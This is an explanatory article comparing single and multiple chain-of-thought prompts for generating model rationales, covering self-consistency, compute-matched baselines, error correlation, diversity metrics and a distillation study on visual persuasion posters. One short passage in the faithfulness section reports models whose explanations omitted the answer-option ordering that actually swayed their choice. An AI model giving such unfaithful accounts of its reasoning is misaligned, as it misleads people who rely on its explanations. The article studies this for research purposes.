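# Do several chain-of-thought prompts give more diverse and more useful explanations than one?

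## Explanations, prompts and what counts as a fair comparison

A language model produces text piece by piece, predicting each piece from what came before, and many current models also accept images. It can answer a question outright or write out its reasons too. The text it writes to explain or reach a judgement is called a rationale or an explanation. Models usually pick each piece of text partly at random, so the same question can produce different rationales, and changing the instruction (the prompt) can vary them further. Researchers therefore collect several explanations of the same thing by running one prompt several times or by using several prompts. Which method works better depends on what the explanations are for and how much they cost to produce.

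*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies models that judge whether an image supports a short message. One image, paired with the message "Make coffee at home", shows a well-equipped kitchen with a coffee machine. A model called it persuasive and cited the machine, but human raters had found it unpersuasive. The model's rationale correctly identifies a relevant object in the picture but treats its presence as proof that the picture is persuasive. The right answer is also less clear-cut than in arithmetic, as four raters gave one image in the same dataset scores of 4, 9, 5 and 3 out of ten.

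### From one chain of thought to several

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which puts a few worked examples into the prompt. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The example answer works out that two cans make six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11 before giving the answer, 11. The model imitates this pattern on a new question. A chain of thought can influence the answer because it comes first, whereas an explanation usually follows the answer. When Wei and colleagues had models write the reasoning after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning.

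A shorter version drops the examples and adds only "Let's think step by step". In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that this phrase raised a general-purpose model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 67.3% to 81.4%. A model specialised in mathematics, which writes out its steps anyway, improved only from 83.8% to 86.1%. Many models now reason even when told not to. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 openly available models to show no working under any circumstances, and the models still answered at length a third of the time. Three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off in their flagship models. So with current models, a chain-of-thought prompt often does not determine whether the model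 reasons, but it can still influence the angle from which the model approaches the question.

A perspective prompt sets the angle a rationale takes. Lee and colleagues wrote prompts for the posters that vary in whether the rationale must cover evidence against the poster as well as for it, and whether it focuses on the whole scene or on particular details. Requiring opposing evidence is a fairly direct remedy for the coffee-machine mistake.

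With these pieces, someone who wants explanations of a poster can arrange the work in four ways:

1. Run one prompt once, for one rationale and one verdict.
2. Run the same prompt several times and let the random choice of words produce the variety. This is repeated sampling.
3. Run several perspective prompts separately, so that the model writes each rationale without seeing the others.
4. Ask for several perspectives inside one response.

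*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, the best-known form of repeated sampling. The method samples several chains of thought and returns the most frequent final answer. It relies on the idea that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer even when they differ, while mistaken ones reach different answers. With 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The vote needs answers from a fixed set, such as "persuasive" and "unpersuasive", so it doesn't work on free text. It also discards the rationales once it has the answers.

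In *Diversity of Thought Improves Reasoning Abilities of LLMs*, Naik, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) objected that random sampling varies the wording without steering the method. They had a model name possible approaches to a type of problem, such as working backwards or drawing a picture, and paired these with personas such as a mathematics professor. They kept the pairs that did best on a small set of trial questions, ran each in its own call and took a majority vote. To reduce the number of calls, a variant puts all the approaches into a single prompt. The model then writes each solution with the earlier ones in its context, so a mistake can spread from one to the next. Naik and colleagues put the rate of such errors below 6.5% on one set of algebra problems.

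### What the explanations are for

Several rationales for one poster can be combined into a single verdict at answer time by a vote, an average or a further model call. They can also be used as training data. Lee and colleagues had large "teacher" models write rationales for about 820 posters under seven prompt templates, which gave roughly 5,700 usable rationales per teacher, and then trained smaller models on them. The teachers were given the correct label before they wrote, so the rationales are label-conditioned. After training, each smaller model answers in a single call.

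Diverse rationales help in voting if they go wrong on different posters, and they help in training if they teach the smaller model to look at things it would otherwise miss. Evidence that perspective prompts help in one therefore does not establish that they help in the other.

"Useful" has at least three meanings in this literature. The simplest is more accurate judgement, meaning that the model classifies more posters the same way the human raters did.

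Another is a more faithful explanation, one that reflects the evidence and process behind the model's decision. *State over Tokens* (2025) contrasts this with a plausible explanation, which convinces a reader and may give a valid argument for the answer even if the model reached it differently. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment that used the order of the answer options to push models towards a particular choice. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often made that choice, and their explanations never mentioned the order. Five perspective prompts can also produce five readable explanations that don't describe how the model decided, because a model told to discuss small details will do so whether or not they affected its verdict.

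The remaining meaning is wider coverage of legitimate views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls the ideal "Overton pluralism", after the Overton window, the range of opinions that people accept as reasonable in public debate. A set of responses meets this ideal if it contains all the potentially reasonable answers, and the paper suggests using multiple samples and prompts for diverse outputs to achieve this. The quality of the views also needs checking. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a system can look more pluralistic simply by generating more views, including unsupported ones.

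These three goals can conflict, and sometimes the choice of data favours one of them. Lee and colleagues kept a poster only if at least 75% of its raters' votes agreed. That makes sense for measuring accuracy, since it gives a stable label, but it also removes the posters that divided raters most, where a range of explanations would have the most to cover.

### Equal cost

Five perspective prompts generate about five times as much text as one prompt, and more text tends to raise accuracy whatever the prompts contain. Comparing five perspectives with a single run therefore cannot separate the value of the perspectives from the value of four extra attempts. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) illustrates the problem with a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its answer three times, making seven calls in all. If the final answer is better than the first, the criticism may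 have helped, or the improvement may come only from making more calls. A fair comparison is with a vote among seven independent attempts. Mirzaei tested a range of such methods against repeated sampling with the same measured compute, on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than repeated sampling, and ten were reliably worse.

Early comparisons of several prompts with one were often unfair in the other direction, favouring the single prompt. Wang and colleagues compared self-consistency, using 40 samples from a single prompt, with an ensemble of one answer from each of three differently written prompts. On grade-school problems with Google's LaMDA-137B, the ensemble scored 18.6% and self-consistency scored 27.7%. They took this as evidence for self-consistency, but comparing three votes with 40 can hardly show whether a new prompt helps more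 than another sample from the same prompt.

A matched budget gives every condition the same number of calls, rationales or tokens (the word pieces that models read and write), and the choice of unit affects the comparison. If the unit is calls, putting several perspectives in one response seems to add almost nothing, although the model still has to write all of them. Mirzaei counts every generated token, including critiques that never reach the final answer. That is stricter, but it leaves out the text the model reads, and perspective prompts with their own worked examples can be long. Naik and colleagues price both input and output, but a cost per question leaves out their search for good approaches, which queried a model 100 times and then tested combinations on trial questions. They reused the results across similar problems, so this extra cost may be small in practice, but a fair comparison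 would give the single prompt the same opportunity for tuning.

A weak baseline can make a new method look better than it is, even when both use the same amount of computation. In the tests by Pushkin and colleagues, the mathematics model scored at most 74.2% with the usual worked examples and 83.8% when given only the problem. A new method that scored 80% would therefore look like an improvement only if it were compared with the first figure. Ariel and colleagues found a similar effect with a commercial model. Chain-of-thought prompting added 2.7 points over a baseline that merely requested a direct answer, but 16.0 points over one where they started the answer for the model and cut it off after a few words. For training, the equivalent precaution is to keep the number of training examples constant while varying the mix of perspectives, as Lee and colleagues did in one of their analyses.

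### Why different perspectives could help

Suppose that each rationale ends in a persuasiveness score, and that each score equals the true value plus some error. The errors average zero and have variance σ², a measure of how widely they spread. Let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two scores: 0 if they have nothing to do with each other, 1 if they always err together. The variance of the sum of m scores consists of m terms of σ² and m(m−1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

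(σ²/m)(1 + (m−1)ρ)

*Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) applies this standard result to answers from language models. With five scores and ρ = 0.8, the average has a variance of 0.84σ², so five rationales are little better than one. With ρ = 0.2, the variance is 0.36σ². If a single score is typically off by two points out of ten, the average is off by about 1.8 points when ρ = 0.8 and 1.2 points when ρ = 0.2.

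More samples cannot make up the difference, because the variance only falls towards ρσ² as m grows. At ρ = 0.8, the variance with a thousand scores is still about 0.8σ², more than twice the variance with five scores at ρ = 0.2. The best theoretical argument for perspective prompts is that a few of them can give a lower variance than any number of samples from one prompt, if samples from one prompt share most of their errors and samples from different prompts share fewer.

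The argument depends heavily on the assumption that every score is unbiased, meaning right on average. Averaging does not remove errors that all the rationales share on a given poster. If a model mistakes relevance for persuasiveness, it will repeatedly overrate the kitchen. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measures the effect of shared error on rough numerical estimates, using 2.51 million answers from 15 open models. Combining thirty answers from one model reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single answer. The answers were drawn independently, but around the same wrong value. If they had also been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%. Most of the models were small and all ran with their reasoning modes off, so the figures may not apply to the strongest current systems.

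Voting has a more severe form of the same weakness. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) observes that if a model's most likely answer is wrong, extra samples only strengthen the wrong majority. Adding other models may not fix this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

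The formula also assumes that all the scores are equally good, and a poor perspective can cancel the gain. Suppose five perspective prompts lower ρ from 0.8 to 0.6, which cuts the variance from 0.84σ² to 0.68σ². If one of the five is biased by two standard deviations (four points out of ten in the poster example), the average is off by a fifth of that, which adds 0.16σ² to the expected squared error and cancels the whole improvement. Random forests, which average many decision trees, involve the same trade-off. *When do Random Forests work?* (2025) reports that restricting each tree's choices makes the trees less correlated but can make each one more biased. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, uses this trade-off to explain why mixed strategy prompts did not improve a vote on olympiad problems.

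Finally, rationales that are worded differently don't necessarily make independent errors. One may praise the gleaming coffee machine and another the inviting kitchen counter, using few of the same words but making the same mistake. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, the spread of answers within a team more than quadrupled, but the team's error changed by at most about 1%.

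The correlation between errors is easy to misestimate. Nitarach reports that the errors of repeated samples were already uncorrelated or slightly negatively correlated, but this doesn't show that perspective prompts have nothing to improve. The estimate compares the votes on each problem with the success rate on the same problem, so it equals −1/(N−1) for N attempts, whatever the votes were. An informative estimate of the correlation ρ has to compare errors across many questions with known answers, and a poster that divides its viewers may have no such answer.

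## How the diversity of explanations is measured

Most studies of explanations compare the texts themselves rather than estimate the correlation between errors. Some count words, some use another model to compare meanings, and some ask a judge to count the different reasons given. These methods can give conflicting results for the same set of explanations, so a claim that several prompts give "more diverse" explanations means little without the name of the measure.

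### Words and phrases

Distinct-1 is the number of different words in a set of texts divided by the total number of words. Distinct-2 does the same for pairs of neighbouring words. A score of 1 means that nothing recurs. Take four short explanations of an imaginary poster:

- A: "the sign shows the message"
- B: "the sign states the message"
- C: "clutter pulls attention off it"
- D: "that placard conveys its slogan"

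A and B have ten words but only five different ones, so their distinct-1 is 0.5. They also contain eight word pairs, of which six are different because "the sign" and "the message" occur in both, so their distinct-2 is 0.75. A and C share no words, and only the second "the" in A is a repeat, so their distinct-1 is 0.9 and their distinct-2 is 1.0. These scores fit the content, since B repeats A's reason and C gives a new one. But A and D also score 0.9 and 1.0, although D only paraphrases A.

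The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If B read "the sign hides the message", it would contradict A, but the pair would still score 0.5 and 0.75.

The score also depends on whether the researcher pools the texts before counting. Four of A's five words are different, so ten copies of A have an average distinct-1 of 0.8 if each copy is scored separately. Pooling the copies lowers the score to 4/50, or 0.08, because only the pooled score reflects repetition between texts.

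Distinct-n also falls as texts get longer. If a writer draws words at random from a list of 1,000 equally common words, the expected number of different words after N draws is 1000 × (1 − 0.999^N). Distinct-1 is then 0.95 for 100 words, 0.63 for 1,000 words and 0.20 for 5,000 words, although the writer's habits never change. In real language, repeats come sooner because words like "the" are so common. This effect matters for perspective prompts, which often ask for different lengths. With one teacher model, the seven templates used by Lee and colleagues gave rationales that averaged from 52 to 164 tokens, depending on the template. Pooling seven rationales instead of two also lowers the score, because the combined text is longer. Cutting every text to the same length solves this, but it removes the endings, where a rationale may weigh the evidence on both sides.

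MTLD, the "measure of textual lexical diversity", is an alternative to distinct-1 that corrects for text length. The calculation goes through a text word by word and keeps a running distinct-1 score. When the score drops below a threshold, usually 0.72, it counts one segment and starts again. MTLD is the number of words divided by the number of segments, so it estimates how many words a text runs before its vocabulary becomes repetitive. A 120-word text with two segments and a 240-word text with four both score 60. An unfinished stretch at the end counts as a fraction of a segment, and the final score averages a forward and a backward pass.

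The usual advice is to use MTLD on texts of at least about 100 words, and many rationales are too short to score reliably on their own. Joining A and B gives a text of only ten words, for which the forward pass gives 10 and the backward pass 5.3. Joining rationales can also hide repetition between them, because the count keeps restarting. Ten identical copies of a long rationale get about the same MTLD as a single copy, whereas their pooled distinct-1 falls to a tenth of the single copy's. MTLD therefore measures the richness of a text's vocabulary better than it measures how much several texts differ.

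A single score also doesn't show which phrases are repeated. A researcher can find them by calculating the share of outputs that contain each sequence of, say, four words. Three of the example rationales in Lee and colleagues' paper include the phrase "fails to be persuasive because". The teacher's instruction for unpersuasive posters is to explain "why this image fails to be persuasive", so the model was probably repeating its prompt.

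The measure should count how many outputs contain a phrase, not how many times the phrase occurs, since 50 occurrences could mean one in each of 50 rationales or ten in each of five. The share of outputs containing the phrase should also be calculated separately for each prompt. If seven prompts each produce their own stock opening, the pooled outputs look varied because each opening appears in only 14% of them, even though it appears in every output from its own prompt.

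Another approach measures how much the wording of the texts overlaps. BLEU, a score from machine translation, compares a text with one or more reference texts. It calculates the share of the text's single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences that also occur in a reference, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the result if the text is shorter than the reference. Self-BLEU applies this score to diversity by comparing each output with the other outputs and averaging the results. Although a high BLEU score is good in translation, a high self-BLEU score means the outputs are repetitive.

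If BLEU counts only single words and pairs, B scores √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63, against A, because four of B's five words and two of its four pairs occur in A. C and D both score zero against A, so BLEU fails on the paraphrase, as distinct-n does. The standard version, which uses sequences of up to four words, also gives zero for A and B. They differ by only one word but share no three-word sequence. Researchers can remove such zeros in short texts by smoothing, but the score then depends on the smoothing method. Self-BLEU also rises with the number of texts, because each new text adds another chance of a match, so the sets compared should be the same size.

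Word-based scores are common in work on explanations. Shangguan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Limited Joint Multimodal Sentiment Reasoning and Classification*, use distinct-1, distinct-2, BLEU and a similarity score to evaluate explanations of the sentiment in posts with text and images. Every explanation follows the same template, with an analysis of the text, an analysis of the image, the resolution of any conflict and a conclusion. Some phrases will therefore recur even when the reasons vary.

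### Similarity of meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A good embedding model should put A close to D and further from C, which none of the word counts can do.

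Lee and colleagues give an example of explanations that differ in wording but are similar in meaning. They had four teacher models explain posters with and without being told the correct label, and kept the pairs in which both explanations supported the same verdict. These pairs averaged 40% on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, but 92% on embedding similarity.

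That second figure may be high largely because the texts share a subject, not because they are nearly identical. On BERTScore, which compares embeddings of words in context, the same pairs averaged 91.8%. They averaged 51.4% after rescaling, which sets the typical score of unrelated texts to zero. This implies that unrelated texts typically score about 83% before rescaling.

The same difficulty arises in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), which reports the agreement between two people who reviewed explanations of harmful memes as a BERTScore of 0.86. That score is strong evidence of agreement if unrelated texts score 0.3 in the same setup, but weak evidence if they score 0.83.

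Inter-prompt similarity is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of rationales written for the same input under different prompts, averaged over inputs. For perspective prompts, the most useful baseline is the same measure computed on several rationales from a single prompt. If similarity is 0.70 between prompts and 0.90 within one prompt, changing the prompt changes the rationale far more than rerunning it does, which suggests a real prompt effect. If the figures are 0.89 and 0.90, the prompts add almost no variety beyond random sampling. The baseline is necessary because even an inter-prompt similarity of 0.89 might reflect a large effect if the similarity between repeated runs were 0.99.

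The baseline similarity between repeated runs of one prompt depends on the sampling temperature, so it should be measured at the same temperature as the similarity between different prompts. With randomness switched off, repeated runs are usually identical and score 1.00, so any rewording of the prompt seems to have an effect. A stricter test adds a control prompt that asks for the same perspective in different words. If rewording alone lowers the similarity to 0.75 and changing the perspective lowers it to 0.70, little of the drop is due to the perspective.

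Lee and colleagues use a different check that needs only one rationale per prompt and poster. They subtract each poster's average embedding from the embeddings of its rationales, which removes most of what is specific to the picture. They then use a statistical test called PERMANOVA to measure the share of the remaining variation that is associated with the prompt. They shuffle the prompt labels within each poster to see what share would arise by chance. A large share means that the rationales from each prompt differ from the others in a consistent way across posters. This difference may be in the line of reasoning or only in something like a heading.

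All such scores depend on the embedding model. Lee and colleagues repeated their calculations with three models. The rankings of prompt pairs by similarity were fairly stable across models, with rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.96. The rankings of posters by the similarity of their rationales were less stable, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.81. Embeddings also tend to reflect the topic of a text more than its argument. "The sign makes the message clear" and "the sign makes the message unclear" may have very similar vectors, though one is praise for the poster and the other is criticism.

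An average can also hide duplicates. Three rationales with pairwise similarities of 0.96, 0.73 and 0.73 have the same average, about 0.81, as three with 0.81, 0.81 and 0.80, but two of the rationales in the first set are nearly identical. The near-duplicate rate is the share of pairs whose similarity reaches a threshold, which Lee and colleagues set at 0.95. The rate is one in three for the first set and zero for the second. It depends on the exact cutoff, since a pair at 0.951 counts but one at 0.949 doesn't. A fixed cutoff also means different things for different embedding models. The correlation between two models' near-duplicate rates was as low as 0.51 among the three models.

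Coverage distance asks how well a small selection represents a larger pool. For every rationale u in the pool U, find the nearest rationale s in the selection S, and average the distances:

coverage distance = (1/|U|) × Σ over u in U of [minimum over s in S of d(u, s)]

Suppose explanations A, B and D lie 0.1 apart from each other and 0.6 from C. If the selection is A and B, the distances from A, B, C and D to the nearest selected explanation are 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.1, which average 0.175. If the selection is A and C, the distances are 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.1, which average 0.05. The second selection covers the pool better because it contains both reasons. A worst-case version takes the largest distance instead of the average, which gives 0.6 for the first selection and 0.1 for the second.

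Lee and colleagues connect the worst-case version to training. Let ρ now be the largest distance from any valid rationale to the nearest one in the training selection. Assume that a model's training loss, its error on a given rationale, changes by at most L for each unit of distance between rationales. Every valid rationale is within ρ of a selected one, so its loss is at most Lρ higher than the selected one's. The worst loss over all valid rationales is therefore at most the worst loss over the selected ones plus Lρ. Better coverage lowers ρ, but it may add rationales that are harder to learn, which would raise the worst loss over the selection. As Lee and colleagues point out, the bound doesn't guarantee that a more diverse selection trains a better model.

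In practice nobody has the full set of valid rationales, and the pool contains only what the models wrote. If no prompt leads to a rationale that mentions clutter, leaving clutter out of the selection doesn't lower its score. The average also gives more weight to common reasons, so in a pool with 90 rationales about the sign and 10 about clutter, a selection that ignores clutter still scores well. The worst-case version penalizes this omission, but a single nonsensical rationale can distort the score.

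Selecting more rationales automatically improves coverage. When Lee and colleagues drew rationales at random, the coverage distance fell from 0.098 with one rationale to 0.044 with five, so a fair comparison uses equal numbers of rationales. Distances from different embedding models also aren't on a common scale. For the same texts, one randomly chosen rationale had a coverage distance of 0.062 under one model and 0.114 under another.

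Effective rank describes how many directions the embeddings spread out in. Lee and colleagues calculate it by dividing the total variance of the embeddings by the variance along the direction of greatest spread. Variances of 6, 1 and 1 along three directions give an effective rank of 8/6, or about 1.3, while variances of 3, 3 and 2 give 8/3, or about 2.7. Other authors use the same name for a formula based on entropy, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

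The effective rank ignores the size of the differences. It would stay the same if all of them shrank to a hundredth of their size, so seven near-copies with unrelated trivial variations can score highly. This may be why it was a poor guide to coverage in Lee and colleagues' study. Under one embedding model, its correlation with coverage distance across posters was −0.03 for one teacher and −0.01 for the other. Its correlation with average similarity was slightly positive, at 0.17 and 0.30, so posters with more similar rationales tended to have a higher effective rank.

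Some of the other measures on their list are the same number in another form. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity, and their "anisotropy", which measures how concentrated the spread is, equals one divided by effective rank. Agreement within either pair is therefore not additional evidence.

### Counting reasons

A more direct method is to ask a judge, usually another language model, whether two responses use the same reasoning. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) do this in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, a study of how models learn from scarce or unreliable feedback. They sample 16 responses to a problem and sort them into groups. The first response starts a group, and GPT-4o compares each later response with one representative of every existing group. A response that differs from all the representatives starts a new group.

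One example asks for the probability that five white and five black balls, drawn one at a time, alternate in colour. One response is a numbered list with bold headings, and the other is a plain paragraph. Both get 1/126 by counting two favourable orders out of 252. The judge correctly groups them together, whereas a word count would have treated the headings as a difference.

The next step turns the groups into a score. If pᵢ is the share of responses in group i, the Shannon entropy is

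H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy, H, is zero if all responses are in one group, and rises as the number of groups grows and as the responses are spread more evenly over them. The exponential of H is the effective number of groups. For sixteen responses, this number is 2 if they split 8 and 8, and 4 if they form four groups of 4. A split of 13, 1, 1 and 1 also has four groups, but its effective number is only 2.0 because three of the strategies are rare.

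Rahman and colleagues then rescale this number. With K groups, their diversity score is (exp(H) − 1)/(K − 1), or zero if there is only one group. The rescaled score measures how evenly a model uses its strategies, not how many it has. Two equal groups score 1, and so do four equal groups or 16 groups of one. The split of 13, 1, 1 and 1 scores 0.33, well below two equal groups, although it contains twice as many strategies. The effective number of groups is therefore the better measure of whether several prompts bring out more reasons than one.

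Their results also show why a count of reasons needs a quality filter. When they trained models on just eight mathematics problems, a Llama model kept a higher diversity score than the Qwen models but improved less on new problems. They then had OpenAI's o3 judge whether the reasoning in each response supported its final answer, whether or not the answer was correct. Llama's advantage disappeared when they counted only the responses that passed, a measure they call faithful diversity, because most of its variety came from reasoning that didn't support the answer. The rescaling makes the raw comparison somewhat uncertain, but the filter clearly matters.

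"Faithful" has a narrower meaning here than in most work on explanations. The judge checks that the reasoning fits the answer, not that the model reached the answer that way. The score also doesn't show how many responses passed the filter. If only three of the 16 pass and each uses a different strategy, the score is 1, the same as for 16 sound responses with 16 strategies. The number that passed should therefore appear next to the score. For posters, a filter would also have to check explanations against the picture. Lee and colleagues show a model describing a first-aid box as a gift box, and without that check, such errors would count as variety.

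The groups depend on the judge's instructions. Rahman and colleagues tell the judge to separate responses that take the same general approach but differ in a crucial step, and a looser instruction would give fewer groups. The order of the responses can matter too. Suppose one rationale cites a coffee machine, another a kitchen counter, and a third both. If the one that cites both comes first, the judge may match the others to it and form one group. If it comes last, there are two groups. o3 agreed with two other models on the faithfulness labels well beyond chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.75 and 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement), but these figures don't cover the grouping.

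Explanations are also harder to sort than solutions, because one rationale can contain several reasons. One of the templates used by Lee and colleagues asks for three visual elements, and a rationale that names the sign, the lighting and the clutter doesn't belong in any single group. It makes more sense to split each rationale into separate reasons and count the different ones in the whole set. The report should also give the number of reasons per rationale, because a prompt that asks for three reasons will collect more than a prompt that asks for one.

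Human raters can replace the model judge. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) had two people rate the diversity of rationales from 1 to 5. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the rating, apparently because the model copied the examples' style and perspective. But their definition of diversity combines wording, form of reasoning and perspective, so a lower rating could come from any of the three. Rating each separately would show which had become less diverse.

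Counting reasons, whether a person or a model does it, doesn't show that an additional reason is useful. *It Helps to Take a Second Opinion* (Patnaik, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) scores usefulness separately, by giving a model the question and the rationale and calculating how likely the model is to produce the correct answer. The score works less well if the rationale gives the answer away. For example, a label-conditioned rationale that begins "this image is persuasive because" could get a high score whatever reason follows.

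### Output formats that look like diversity

Perspective prompts often prescribe a layout as well as an angle. In the templates used by Lee and colleagues, one rationale has the labels "Image description" and "Persuasiveness", another has "Positive", "Negative" and "Overall reasoning", and others have no labels inside the text. These different labels can raise diversity scores even if the reasons are identical. For example, two copies of sentence A have a distinct-1 of 0.4 and a distinct-2 of 0.5. Adding "Persuasiveness" to the start of one copy and "Positive" to the start of the other raises the scores to 0.5 and 0.6.

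Embeddings can also reflect labels, lists and length, and comparing repeated runs of one prompt doesn't correct for this. Layout differs between prompts but not between repeated runs, so it widens the gap between 0.90 and 0.70. The problem is worse when training rewards a model for a combined diversity score, because the model can produce new headings more easily than new reasons.

The simplest remedy is to delete the labels and recalculate the scores. A more thorough one is to have a model rewrite every rationale as a plain list of claims, although this may make the texts more alike. A control prompt that changes only the layout shows how much of the difference comes from format.

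| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | Effect of an imposed format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 and distinct-2 | Repeated words and word pairs | Paraphrases of one reason; opposite reasons in similar words; falls with length | New labels raise the score |
| MTLD | Narrow vocabulary, largely independent of length | Whole rationales that repeat each other; unreliable on short texts | Small in long texts, larger in short ones |
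| N-gram frequency | Which stock phrases recur, and in what share of outputs | Reasons that recur in new words | Labels show up as stock phrases, so they are easy to spot |
| BLEU-based overlap | Shared word sequences between outputs | Paraphrases; near-copies with no long shared sequence | Different labels lower the overlap |
| Inter-prompt similarity | Differences in content, if compared with similarity within one prompt | Opposite arguments on the same topic; duplicates hidden by the average | Can look like a prompt effect |
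| Near-duplicate rate | Pairs that say almost the same thing | Repetition just below the threshold | Can push duplicates below the threshold |
| Coverage distance | Parts of the pool that a selection leaves out | Reasons that no prompt produced | Rewards a selection with many layouts |
| Effective rank | Variation in several directions | How large the differences are | Each layout can add a direction |
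| Judge-based groups with entropy | Different lines of reasoning, and how evenly they occur | Quality of the reasons; several reasons in one rationale; number of groups, if rescaled | Small if the judge ignores layout |
| Faithful diversity | Different lines of reasoning that support their answers | Whether the model really decided that way; how few responses passed | Small if the judge ignores layout |

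## Training on seven kinds of explanation: effects on accuracy and faithfulness

To test whether varied explanations make good training data, Lee and colleagues trained four small "student" models on the rationales the teachers wrote under the seven prompt templates. The students were Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Phi-3.5-Vision, Gemma-3-4B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, and each learned from a larger teacher in its own model family. Each split had about 823 posters for training and 206 for testing, and no message appeared in both sets. Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure with five random seeds, each giving a different split, and averaged the results.

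In training, a student model learns to write the teacher's rationale for a poster and then the correct verdict, "Yes" or "No". Training changes only a small set of weights added to the language part of the model. The part that processes the picture does not change, so any improvement comes from how the student uses the visual information.

The main score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on persuasive posters and the accuracy on unpersuasive ones. A student that always answers "Yes" scores 50%. Before training, LLaVA answered "Yes" almost every time and scored 50.6%, while the other three students scored between 61.7% and 65.2%. Telling the students to reason before answering lowered three of their scores by up to 8.3 points. After training on rationales from all seven templates, the four students scored between 72.5% and 75.7%.

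### One template against seven

Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen and Phi on one template at a time. Qwen scored between 66.2% and 74.1% with one template and 76.6% with all seven merged. Phi scored between 60.0% and 70.0% with one template and 74.6% with all seven.

This comparison favours the merged set, which has about 5,700 rationales against about 820 for a single template. The merged set gives the student seven explanations of each poster, and a second explanation might help even if it came from the same template. Rationale length explains little of the difference, since its correlation with balanced accuracy was only 0.236 for Qwen and 0.305 for Phi.

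The lead on Qwen is also less certain than it looks. In the main experiment, Qwen averaged 75.1% with the merged set over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Using that average instead of 76.6% reduces the lead over the best template from 2.5 points to 1.0. On Phi, the five-seed average was 74.8%, which leaves a lead of almost five points.

Qwen did best with the template for plain explanations of three or four sentences, and Phi with the template for one or two sentences. Neither template requires opposing evidence. The two that do, which address the coffee-machine mistake most directly, gave 66.7% and 67.0% on Qwen and 66.6% and 69.4% on Phi. Requiring opposing evidence was therefore not enough to produce a good training set. The results also suggest a practical reason to merge templates, since nobody could have known beforehand which one would suit a given student.

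### Four kinds against two

In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues gave every training set the same number of rationales: 1,520, a little under two per poster. They sorted the rationales into four kinds, according to whether they included opposing evidence and whether they concerned the whole scene or details. One set had 380 rationales of each kind. The other four sets each combined two kinds that differed in only one respect, with 760 rationales of each. In one of these sets, for example, every rationale concerned the whole scene, and half included opposing evidence.

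The table shows balanced accuracy in per cent, averaged over five seeds. The "revised" columns show results for the same experiment after a quality check on the rationales.

| Student | Labels only | Best two-kind mix | Four-kind mix | Best two-kind mix, revised | Four-kind mix, revised | All seven templates, about 5,700 rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 74.6 | 73.7 | 75.4 | 73.4 | 74.1 | 75.1 |
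| Phi | 73.7 | 69.4 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 74.8 |
| Gemma | 72.1 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 72.4 | 73.1 | 75.7 |
| LLaVA | 72.9 | 68.2 | 68.6 | 68.3 | 67.0 | 72.5 |

With the original rationales, the four-kind mix beat the best two-kind mix on every student, by 0.4 to 1.7 points. These margins are small for a test set of about 206 posters, where one point is about two posters. But the comparison favors the two-kind mixes, because the best of their four noisy results tends to be inflated by luck. If all five mixes were equally good and the students' results were independent, the four-kind mix would have a 1 in 625 chance of coming top on all four students. The students share their test posters, so the real chance is higher, but the pattern is still some evidence for the four-kind mix.

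The four-kind mix has a larger advantage for someone who has to choose a mix without testing them all, because Qwen, Phi and Gemma each had a different best two-kind mix. The four-kind mix beat the average of the two-kind mixes by 2.0 to 2.5 points on Qwen, Gemma and LLaVA and by 5.5 points on Phi.

Lee and colleagues also matched the number of training tokens by giving sets with shorter rationales more steps, so the number of times the students trained on each correct label varied between sets. Phi made about nine passes over the mix without opposing evidence, about six over the four-kind mix, and fewer than five over the mix in which every rationale has opposing evidence. This may explain some of the differences in results between mixes.

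The experiment compares two kinds of explanation with four, so it does not directly test whether several prompts are better than one. Two of the four kinds contain more than one template, so even a two-kind mix can draw on several prompts. The experiment also lacks a set of 1,520 rationales from a single template, with about two samples per poster, so it cannot show whether a second perspective teaches a student more than a second sample from the same prompt.

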